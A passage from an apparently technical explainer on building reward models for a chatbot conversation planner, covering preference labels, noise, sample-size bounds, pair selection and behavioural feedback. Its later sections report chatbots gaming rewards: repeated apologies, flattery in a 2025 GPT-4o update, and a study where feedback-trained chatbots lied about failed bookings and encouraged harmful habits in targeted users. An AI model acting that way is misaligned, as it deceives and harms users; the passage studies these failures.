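4. Ask one specific question, such as "In which conversation did the user get closer to a solution?"
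5. Give some pairs to several raters, and record who chose what.

Public single-reply data can still help with an initial model. The more expensive continuation pairs can then correct what those data leave out.

### Noise and disagreement

Raters with identical tastes sometimes choose differently, because each choice is partly random. In the toy example, the plain reply has a true reward of 0.6 and the flattering reply has 0.4. With these rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater picks the plain reply 55% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises this only to 57%. If raters were more consistent, so that the formula multiplied the reward difference by ten, one rater would pick the plain reply 88% of the time and a majority of three would pick it 96% of the time.

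Preference labels alone can't be used to separate the size of a difference in quality from the consistency of the raters, because only the product of the two affects their choices. A learned score of 2 might mean a large difference or a small one that careful raters nearly always notice. This matters if the planner adds the learned score to another quantity, such as a penalty for each extra turn.

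If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the builder needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to estimate the weights equally well from closely matched pairs. An error rate of 5% requires 1.2 times as many labels, 30% about six times, 40% 25 times and 45% 100 times. Sun and colleagues simulated these error rates. Clear instructions that lower the error rate from 40% to 30% therefore help as much as quadrupling the number of labels.

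Collecting more labels does not remove genuine disagreement. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, the Bradley-Terry model gives short answers a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. It would give the same difference if everyone slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time. A planner that always keeps its answers short would suit everyone a little in the second case, but would disappoint the same 40% of users every time in the first.

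Sometimes a single score per conversation style cannot describe the labels. If three equally large groups rank three styles as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, although the true split is 67-33.

Asking raters to repeat some judgments helps separate noise from disagreement. If raters repeat their own earlier choice 90% of the time but agree with one another only 65% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from different tastes or readings of the question. The builder can clarify the question, add information about the user to the reward model's input, or train separate models for different groups. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats differing preferences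 as a major challenge, alongside choosing what to label.

### Features that accompany preferred text

Preferred replies often share features that aren't the reason people prefer them. If these features nearly always occur with the actual reason in the labelled data, a reward model can't separate the two, as with flattery in the toy example.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reward model that learned to score replies highly if they contained an apology. When the researchers trained a chatbot to maximise its scores from this model, it apologised repeatedly because apologies earned inflated rewards, and the training collapsed. This single case shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

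Raters can produce such a score even if they are indifferent to apologies. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one reply that apologises and one that doesn't. Only one reply in each pair fixes the user's problem, and in 80 pairs it is the apologetic one. Raters pick the reply that fixes the problem 90% of the time, whether or not it apologises. The apologetic reply then wins 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74 times. If the embedding records the apology clearly but the fix only faintly, a model that relies on the apology gives the apology a score of ln(74/26) = 1.05.

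Collecting pairs that differ only in the apology fixes this. Raters will split evenly on these pairs, so the model can fit them only by moving the weight on apologies towards zero. The pairs teach the model nothing about corrections, though, so they don't help if the embedding represents corrections too weakly.

Length is harder to isolate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Huang and colleagues trained a small LLM, Qwen2.5-3B, against a fixed reward model with a standard reinforcement learning method, and its answers became 43% longer. The share of its answers that an LLM judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 15.8% to 26.0%. After a correction for length, the share rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, so the gain was over a third smaller. Anyone building a reward model can make a similar check on human labels. If the longer reply wins 65% of the labelled pairs,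 a rule that always picks the longer reply is 65% accurate, and a reward model with 68% accuracy may have learned little more than to prefer longer replies.

Flattery needs a different treatment if raters enjoy it. They would then prefer the more flattering conversation in pairs that differ only in flattery, so training on those pairs would keep the reward model's weight on flattery. This is label error in the sense of the toy example, and the builder has to change the question. Asking which conversation solved more of the user's problem reduces the effect of flattery compared with asking which one the rater liked better. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings from users cost less than paid raters, but the builder can't choose the question behind them.

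### How many pairs the model needs

Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for a linear score, r = θ · φ, where φ is a fixed vector of d numbers. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ*. The builder estimates θ̂ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. With n labelled pairs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

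‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C × √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

C is a fixed constant, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable when the pairs don't cover every direction. At 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is about 3, so for a large embedding the main quantity is √(d/n).

| Pairs | d = 4,096 | d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
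| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 640,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. To keep √(d/n) the same, SCOPE's 4,096-dimensional embedding needs 64 times as many pairs as a 64-dimensional one.

These values leave out the constants, which can be large. The quantity γ is 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. Dividing √(d/n) by γ multiplies it by 5.1 when LB = 1, 9.5 when LB = 2 and 150 when LB = 5. The factor is large because raters almost always choose the same side when the scores differ greatly, so their labels reveal little about the exact size of the difference.

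With LB = 1, n = 10,000 pairs and d = 4,096, the bound is about 3.3 even with C = 1. The assumptions already limit the error in a score difference to 4, so the bound adds little. It is more useful for showing how the error changes with d and n than for predicting how large the error will be.

Models often perform better in practice than the formula suggests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, small models were useful even though √(d/n) ranged from 2.0 down to 0.45. One reason could be that real embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Zhu and colleagues similarly expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

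A builder can use this by keeping only the 64 directions in which logged conversations vary most. The true reward may depend on a discarded direction, so the probe from the embedding test is worth repeating on the shortened vectors. The bound also requires a fixed embedding, so it doesn't apply when training the reward model fine-tunes the LLM beneath it.

### Why coverage matters as much as the number of pairs

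The double bars in the bound do not stand for ordinary distance. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in pair i. Leaving out the small λ term, the norm of an error e in the weights is

‖e‖ = √[mean of (e · Δᵢ)² over the labelled pairs]

This is the typical error in the predicted score difference *on pairs like those already labelled*. It can be tiny even when the error on other pairs is large.

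The toy example has an extreme lack of coverage. The model learned the weights (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), so e = (−0.5, 0.5). If the differences in solution and flattery are equal in every labelled pair, as in (0.3, 0.3), then e · Δᵢ is always zero, and the norm is zero however many pairs the builder collects. But the plain and flattering replies differ by (0.2, −0.6), which gives an error of −0.4, enough to reverse their order.

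Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this kind of failure persists for any number of labels above one. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward yields, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than choosing the best action. In simulations with 10 to 500 labels, run 100 times at each size, the error in the norm shrank as labels accumulated, but the choices remained poor. An estimator that lowers its reward estimates for poorly covered actions did improve with more labels.

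Partial coverage is more common than none, and it can greatly increase the number of labels needed. In the toy example, suppose the mean squared difference between paired replies is 0.178 in the direction where solution and flattery rise together, but only 0.002 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A balanced set of pairs would have 0.09 in each. When comparing the plain and flattering replies, the variance of the estimate is then about 36 times larger with the unbalanced set than with a balanced set of the same size, so 10,000 unbalanced pairs give about the same precision as 280 balanced ones.

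When people compare two continuations, the relevant Δ is the difference between the two branches' feature vectors, each summed over its turns. If one branch is more flattering than the other by 0.3 in the first turn and less flattering by 0.3 in the second, the differences cancel and the pair provides no information about the weight on flattery. Differences have more chances to cancel in long branches. A builder can check for this by computing Δ before paying anyone to read the text.

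### Choosing which pairs to label

The builder can compute Δ for any pair without a label, so they can choose the most useful pairs before asking people to rate them. Based on their bound, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose Δ is least covered by the earlier labels. Shen and colleagues also consider how predictable the rater's answer is.

Their measure is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely a set of labels determines the weights:

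I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first item, and ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ is the matrix of products of Δᵢ's coordinates. With many labels, the inverse of I approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when pᵢ is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a 99% predicted preference to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where we would learn little about either player from the result.

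When pairs differ only along the direction that determines the score, increasing one factor reduces the other. If t is the difference in score, the information about the weight on that direction is proportional to t² × p(1 − p). This product is 0.01 at t = 0.2, rises to a maximum of 0.44 at t = 2.4 and falls to 0.09 at t = 6. At the maximum, the rater picks the better reply about 92% of the time. Along a direction that doesn't affect the predicted score, p stays near 50%, so the largest available difference is the most informative.

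To compare whole batches, Shen and colleagues use the determinant of I, a criterion called D-optimality. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights. Suppose the toy reward model currently has the mistaken weights (0.5, 0.5), and the builder can afford to label two of these four pairs:

| Pair | Difference in solution | Difference in flattery | Predicted preference for first item |
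|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | 45% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50.4% |

Three selection rules give three different answers:

| Rule | Pairs chosen | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to 50% | C and D | 0.00001 |
| Largest predicted difference in score | A and B | 0 |
| D-optimality | A and C | 0.0093 |

The first rule wastes a label on D, whose replies are nearly identical. The second selects two pairs whose replies differ in the same direction, so the labels still can't separate the effect of solutions from that of flattery. D-optimality selects A and C, whose replies differ in two separate directions and by enough to be informative. C compares the plain and flattering replies, which the current model ranks in the wrong order.

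In practice, reward models are often networks with several layers. The final score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so Shen and colleagues apply the formula to those outputs. They then repeatedly choose a batch of pairs, get labels and retrain the whole network. One version also includes the information from pairs labelled in earlier rounds, which makes the rule less likely to choose pairs that cover the same directions again.

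Testing every possible batch would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation. It starts as if every candidate pair were in the batch, calculates how much the determinant depends on each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest effects. Because it rates each pair separately, it can select two near-duplicates. Small batches reduce this problem because the model is updated before the next batch is chosen.

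One experiment compared eight methods for choosing which pairs of replies to label, using the Helpful and Harmless data and replies from three LLMs of two to eight billion parameters. Each round drew 500 prompts, with 22,500 possible pairs of replies to the same prompt, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs. The tests measured how well each reward model ranked 500 replies to a prompt and how good its top-ranked reply was. The two D-optimal methods did best and varied least between runs, and they improved further with smaller batches. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent retraining is practical.

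These experiments differ from the conversation planner's case because existing reward models supplied the labels, the items were single replies, and the method depends on features that already capture what matters. Human disagreement could weaken the advantage. Under the formula, a prediction near 50% means a label will be informative, but if the prediction is near 50% because raters want different things or are guessing, another label adds less information than the formula implies. A builder can spend a tenth of the labelling budget on randomly chosen pairs, to measure whether the selection rule helps and to have an unbiased sample for testing.

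D-optimality reduces uncertainty about all the weights, including those that rarely affect a decision. Shen and colleagues mention an alternative, G-optimality, which reduces uncertainty in the predictions for specified embeddings. They preferred D-optimality partly because it doesn't require anyone to specify embeddings. A builder who has a planner can record which embeddings the planner's rollouts reach and choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the predictions for them.

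These points are predicted vectors, so raters have no text to read. The builder would have to find real conversations whose embeddings lie nearby, or have an LLM continue the conversation until it reaches a similar point. If neither produces a close match, raters can't label that region directly, and the reward model can only extrapolate its score there.

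## Using labels from classifiers, model judges and user behaviour

A builder can fit a reward model without asking anyone to compare replies. A program can score every conversation in a log, or an LLM can write pairs of conversations in which one is deliberately worse. Users also show what they liked when they react to a reply, ask for another one or stop writing. A builder can collect millions of these labels, but each is only a proxy for the quality the builder wants.

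### Message length and harm scores

SCOPE's two labels, message length and harmfulness, come from programs that score the text of existing conversations. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues name two sources of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million logged conversations between people and LLMs) and DailyDialog (everyday dialogues between people), but their main text mentions only LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each program scores every conversation on one scale, whereas comparisons between replies to the same message only rank those replies against each other.

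Chen and colleagues use message length as a label because they treat it as a proxy for engagement and because many LLM providers charge by the token. The pricing reason has nothing to do with whether the conversation went well. The label also ignores why the user wrote so much. For example, a user whose refund is lost may write eighty tokens about everything they've tried, and the label would rank that conversation above one where the refund arrived and the user wrote four tokens of thanks. Length makes more sense as a label in casual chat, where people have little reason to write at length unless they want to.

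An LLM played the user in SCOPE's tests, with instructions to keep its responses short and to feel free to ask questions. The tests therefore show that SCOPE can get longer messages from this LLM, which is weaker evidence that it can engage people. They also show that a substitute for the label can do worse than random choice. One comparison method had no access to the user's future messages, so it picked the longest candidate reply. On openers from DailyDialog, the simulated user wrote 72 fewer tokens than with randomly chosen replies.

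The other label, Llama Guard 2's harm score, covers both sides of the conversation. SCOPE reuses the classifier's weights, which eliminates fit error on real text but leaves all the label error. For example, a chatbot counts as harmless by this measure even if it refuses every request or politely gives the wrong refund deadline.

Classifiers also flag some harmless conversations by mistake, and these make up a larger share of the flags when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of logged conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 80 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so 71% of its flags are wrong. A reward model trained on enough labels would mostly average out these errors if they were random, but if they cluster on one subject, such as questions about prescription drugs, it learns to give conversations on that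 subject lower scores.

### Preference pairs written by an LLM

Instead of paying people for pairs of conversations that differ over several turns, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, have an LLM write them. They start from the Skywork preference dataset, in which most pairs have a single turn or differ only in the last turn, and add pairs made as follows:

1. Take a conversation of at most five turns, cut it after a randomly chosen turn, and make two copies of the opening part.
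2. In each copy, have an LLM play the user and write the next message.
3. In the first copy, have an LLM answer that message normally.
4. In the second copy, have the LLM invent a related but different request and write an answer that suits the invented request but not the real one. Keep only the answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to five turns, then label the first copy as better.

For example, if a user asks how to get their money back for a broken lamp, the worse copy of the conversation might explain how to exchange it. That answer is well written and polite, so the reward model can't use bad grammar or rudeness to identify the worse conversation. Nobody checks the label, and it is wrong if the exchange suits the user better.

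Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google LLM, played both the user and the assistant. After removing long conversations, Li and colleagues had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 new ones. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter LLM, as a reward model twice, once on the original pairs alone and once on both sets.

Each of the two reward models guided a chatbot through three-turn conversations, picking one of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn. Gemini then compared the finished conversations in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. It preferred the conversations guided by the model trained with the extra pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, which mostly tests judgments of single replies, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2% with the extra pairs. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions,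 where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

Gemini wrote the new training pairs, played the user in the conversation test and judged the result, so the test measures agreement with Gemini, including any preferences that people don't share. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The training schedule may also have favoured the augmented model. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, which is about 2.2 passes through the baseline's smaller dataset and 1.5 through the augmented model's larger one. Li and colleagues recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, so the baseline may have overfitted slightly.

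The pairs have gaps that matter to a planner. Each simulated user is prompted for the next question the user would ask, so it has little opportunity to say thanks and leave, or to give up in anger. The worse conversation in each pair always fails by answering the wrong question. In the toy example, such pairs would differ mostly in how far the problem is solved and hardly at all in flattery, so they would help determine the weight on solving the problem but barely constrain the weight on flattery.

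Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, use a simpler rule to label replies in multi-turn conversations. They count a stronger LLM's reply as better than a weaker one's (GPT-4.1's over GPT-3.5 Turbo's, for example). They trained a chatbot, not a reward model, on these pairs, and compared its replies late in a conversation with its own replies to the same requests asked alone. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations raised the late replies' win rate from 35% to 44%. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had also written some of the preferred replies. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to recognise the stronger LLM's style, which could be easier than learning what makes its replies better.

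### What users' behaviour records

Users produce labels without being asked to rate anything, but most of their actions have more than one explanation.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends another message | The reply was engaging | The problem isn't solved yet |
| Asks for a new version of the reply | The reply was poor | The user is curious about other versions |
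| Leaves a thumbs-up or a heart | The reply was good | The user is saying goodbye, or enjoyed the flattery |
| Corrects the chatbot | The chatbot misunderstood | The request was ambiguous, or the user changed their mind |
| Comes back the next day | The chatbot was useful | The same problem has come back |

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested several behavioural labels in a Chai Research app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They drew the labels from 50 million partial conversations and used them to train reward models based on GPT-2, a small LLM. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

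One label marks a reply as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it. K = 2 worked best, so the last two replies of every conversation count as bad. That may be reasonable for entertainment, but it works poorly for customer service. A chatbot that solves a refund problem in two replies gets two bad labels, while one that takes ten gets eight good labels and two bad ones.

Another label marks a reply as bad if the user asked for a new version, which the app calls a retry. For thirty days, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot guided by one label, the other, or both. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

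| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The uncertainty on the last column is about 4.5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. A builder who tested only conversation length would have chosen the label that did worst at bringing people back. The number of returning users is also a proxy, since the experiment didn't measure whether the app was good for them. The paper has placeholders in place of a few numbers, so its exact values are somewhat uncertain.

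Star ratings helped less. About 84% were the maximum of four stars, so a top rating provided little information. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

User behaviour also reflects things other than the text of the reply. When Irvine and colleagues deliberately delayed replies, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. Equally good replies can therefore appear to differ in quality if a log mixes fast and slow periods. If the trend continued, a three-second delay for planning would shorten conversations by about 9%, and planning would have to improve replies enough to make up for that.

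Google used user behaviour to test a conversation planner for its Assistant, described in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023). Cohen and Boutilier consider looking ahead and replanning essential to engaging conversations. The system represented the conversation with embeddings from language models and used reinforcement learning to choose among candidate replies that changed from turn to turn. Google trained it on crowd-sourced data, then compared it with a supervised model in a live experiment with Assistant users, where it did substantially better on several measures. Because the training data was separate from the behaviour used in the test, the improvement is less likely to have come from exploiting flaws in the training labels.

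### Meta's reward model for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to come back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

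Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter LLM on it to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. Raising the share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 111, so a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. This doesn't affect the ranking of single replies, but a planner that adds up expected hearts over several turns has to convert the predictions to real probabilities first.

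The model predicted live behaviour well. Han and colleagues used it to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of these versions specifically to earn hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on a mixture of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

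| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The extra farewells came from a pattern in the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye in other situations too, such as each time one user repeatedly typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

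Hearts increased in live use, so the reward model was broadly right about what earns them. Label error therefore explains much of the lost helpfulness. Fit error may explain some of the unnecessary farewells, since Han and colleagues don't report whether those replies earned hearts. The logs may also have contained few farewells in the middle of confused conversations.

Chai's label for continuing would tend to have the opposite effect, because a farewell usually ends the conversation. A farewell is a good reply if the user already has what they came for and a bad one otherwise, but neither label records whether they have it.

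Han and colleagues made sure their reward model had little preference for long or short replies, and the average length changed by no more than 2%, but the chatbot still learned other shortcuts: saying goodbye and sounding more cheerful. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A planner that used only the heart score would lack that correction.

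### When users approve of bad replies

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made it flatter users and agree with bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

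In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study how training on feedback affects a chatbot. They started with a safety-trained LLM with eight billion parameters and had other LLMs play users who gave positive or negative feedback. They then repeatedly trained the chatbot to produce more of what these users liked and less of what they disliked.

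In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Similarly, if a chatbot falsely writes "Your refund is on its way", the user may well give it a thumbs-up. The rating accurately records the user's opinion at that moment, but a reward model that predicts such ratings perfectly will prefer the lie to an honest report of the problem.

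In another scenario, users talk to a chatbot therapist about harmful habits, and some give positive feedback when it encourages those habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else appropriately. An average rating would hardly reveal this, because if approval among that 2% rose from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

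Williams and colleagues mixed safety training into the process and used LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. These measures helped in some scenarios but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble, and they describe one, in which users ask for advice about risky actions, as unrealistic. A planner that selects from five candidates also has less opportunity to deceive than a chatbot under training, since it can send a lie only if the LLM proposes one. But if the builder later trains the LLM on conversations the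 planner selected, lies that earned approval could become more common among the candidates.

### Why builders still use these labels

User behaviour can supply far more labels than paid raters can. By the earlier estimate, 100 hours of paid work yields about 770 comparisons of two continuations. Meta's training set contained 100,000 replies with hearts, which would take about 100 million replies to collect if users gave hearts to one in a thousand. At Chai, training the reward model on ten times as many examples added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5.0 for using ten times as many parameters.

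Labels based on user behaviour come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Users also know things that a rater can't see in the text, such as whether a refund arrived. And logs record what happened next, so nobody has to simulate it.

A builder can train several scores on the plentiful labels and use a small number of human comparisons to weight them. Suppose four reward models predict whether the user will continue, whether they will ask for a new reply, whether they will leave a heart, and whether the conversation is harmful. The final score is a weighted sum of the four predictions, so the human comparisons only have to determine four weights instead of 4,096. With 770 comparisons, the quantity √(d/n) from the earlier error bound falls from 2.3 to 0.07. If raters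 see that users mostly leave hearts for cheerfulness, their comparisons can reduce the weight on hearts. But the final score can't measure whether the user's problem was solved if none of the four predictions captures it.

Some requirements work better as a limit than as a term in the sum. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a cheerful farewell can't make up for an unhelpful reply. A planner could remove candidate replies below a minimum helpfulness score, then choose the best of the rest. If the minimum is too high, however, the planner may remove a short goodbye when the user has nothing left to ask.

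## Choosing the training objective

Training a reward model on embeddings and labels requires a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. A planner adds the scores over turns and averages them over the user's possible answers, so it needs more than a correct ranking of replies. The choice of loss determines whether those sums and averages are meaningful.

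| Objective | Loss for one example | Labels it needs | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (r(z) − y)² | A number y for each conversation | The average label of conversations like this one |
| Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(r(z₁) − r(z₂)) | Pairs in which a rater preferred z₁ to z₂ | Only differences have a meaning: the log-odds of preferring one to the other |
| Classification | −ln σ(r(z₁)) − ln(1 − σ(r(z₂))) | The same pairs, split into winners and losers | The log-odds of winning a comparison with a random opponent |

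Here r is the score, σ is the logistic function, and the log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

### Squared error on numeric labels

For a group of similar conversations, the score with the smallest squared error is their average label, so the output has the same units as the label. If the label is the length of the user's messages, a score of 80 means that users in such conversations write about 80 tokens. Chen and colleagues use this loss for SCOPE, and they label parts of conversations as well as complete ones. A planner needs this because most of the conversations it scores are unfinished.

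Squaring the error gives unusual conversations a lot of influence. If the model predicts 80 tokens and the user pastes in an error log of 2,000, that one mistake adds about as much to the loss as a thousand ordinary mistakes of 60 tokens each. Training on the logarithm of the length reduces this effect but changes what the planner maximises, since going from 10 tokens to 20 then counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

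People's ratings can also supply the numbers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preference labels to a dataset of rated replies, so that researchers could compare training on ratings with training on preferences for the same replies. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) made this comparison across many base LLMs and found that models trained to predict ratings did much better than Bradley-Terry models. An earlier comparison, on models of about 70 billion parameters, had found little difference. The preference data leave out pairs that raters couldn't tell apart, which may have put the Bradley-Terry models at a disadvantage. Raters also answered different questions when rating replies and when comparing them, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap.

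### One Bradley-Terry step

Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley-Terry model as a contest in which each item has a strength, e^r, and wins in proportion to it. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show what this implies about raters. Each reply has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the higher total, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives a similar model named after Thurstone.)

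The logistic distribution must also be equally wide for every pair. If raters understand refunds better than tax, their choices about tax will be closer to random, and the model will learn smaller differences between good and bad advice on tax than on refunds.

For a linear score r = w · z, training on one pair changes the weights by

step size × (1 − p) × (z₁ − z₂)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the rater's actual choice. The more the choice surprises the model, the more the weights change.

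In the toy example, suppose a rater prefers a reply at (0.9, 0.5) to one at (0.2, 0.1) because it solves more of the problem. The difference is (0.7, 0.4). With both weights at zero, the two replies have equal scores, so p = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.5 × (0.7, 0.4) = (0.35, 0.20).

Flattery gains weight even though the rater cared only about the solution. The label records which reply won but not why, so the update changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the replies. A second step on the same pair, with p now at 58%, raises the weights to about (0.64, 0.37). Training on this pair alone would keep increasing them, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. A penalty on large weights stops this, as do similar pairs with the opposite label.

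A pair that separates the two features can lower the weight on flattery. Suppose the second step instead uses a rater's preference for the plain reply at (0.6, 0.1) over the flattering one at (0.4, 0.7). The difference is (0.2, −0.6), and the weights move from (0.35, 0.20) to (0.45, −0.11). This step is too large because it makes the weight on flattery negative, but smaller steps on many such pairs would bring that weight close to zero.

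Suppose the builder has few pairs of this kind, and training ends with weights of 0.8 on the solution and 0.4 on flattery. The fitted model then scores the plain reply 0.52 and the flattering one 0.60, so it ranks the wrong reply higher. It also predicts that raters would choose the flattering reply 52% of the time, since σ(0.60 − 0.52) ≈ 0.52.

The scores of 0.52 and 0.60 mean nothing on their own, because adding 10 to both would leave every prediction the same. A rule such as "never send a reply that scores below zero" would therefore be arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter, for example, can't treat such a score as a probability without further calibration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging these models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and effect in use.

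### Treating winners and losers separately

Sun and colleagues ask whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry formula. Their alternative splits each pair into two examples, labelled "won" and "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict each label from that example's embedding. The score is the classifier's log-odds of "won". Using a classifier lets the builder choose methods such as LightGBM, which don't fit easily into a loss that compares two outputs of the same model.

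The argument for this method is that some uses of a reward model need only a correct ranking. If a program draws 500 replies and sends the one with the highest score, any score that ranks the replies correctly will select the same reply. A score has what Sun and colleagues call order consistency if, for any two items, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher score.

A reward model can still learn the right order from noisy labels. If raters choose the better reply more than half the time for every pair, the ranking that agrees with the most labels in the long run is the true one. The classifier relies on the related fact that a better reply wins more often when compared with the same mix of other replies.

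Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but its conditions are hard to meet. It covers all but a share δ of reward differences, provided the model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, any model will disagree with at least 10% of them in the long run. Then δ must be at least 0.67, so the guarantee may cover only a third of reward differences.

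The experiments provide better support. Sun and colleagues did over 12,000 runs with six LLMs and the Helpful and Harmless prompts, using existing reward models to supply the labels. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 replies, and the researchers measured how much this improved the score from the labelling model, which they treated as the true score.

- The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks.
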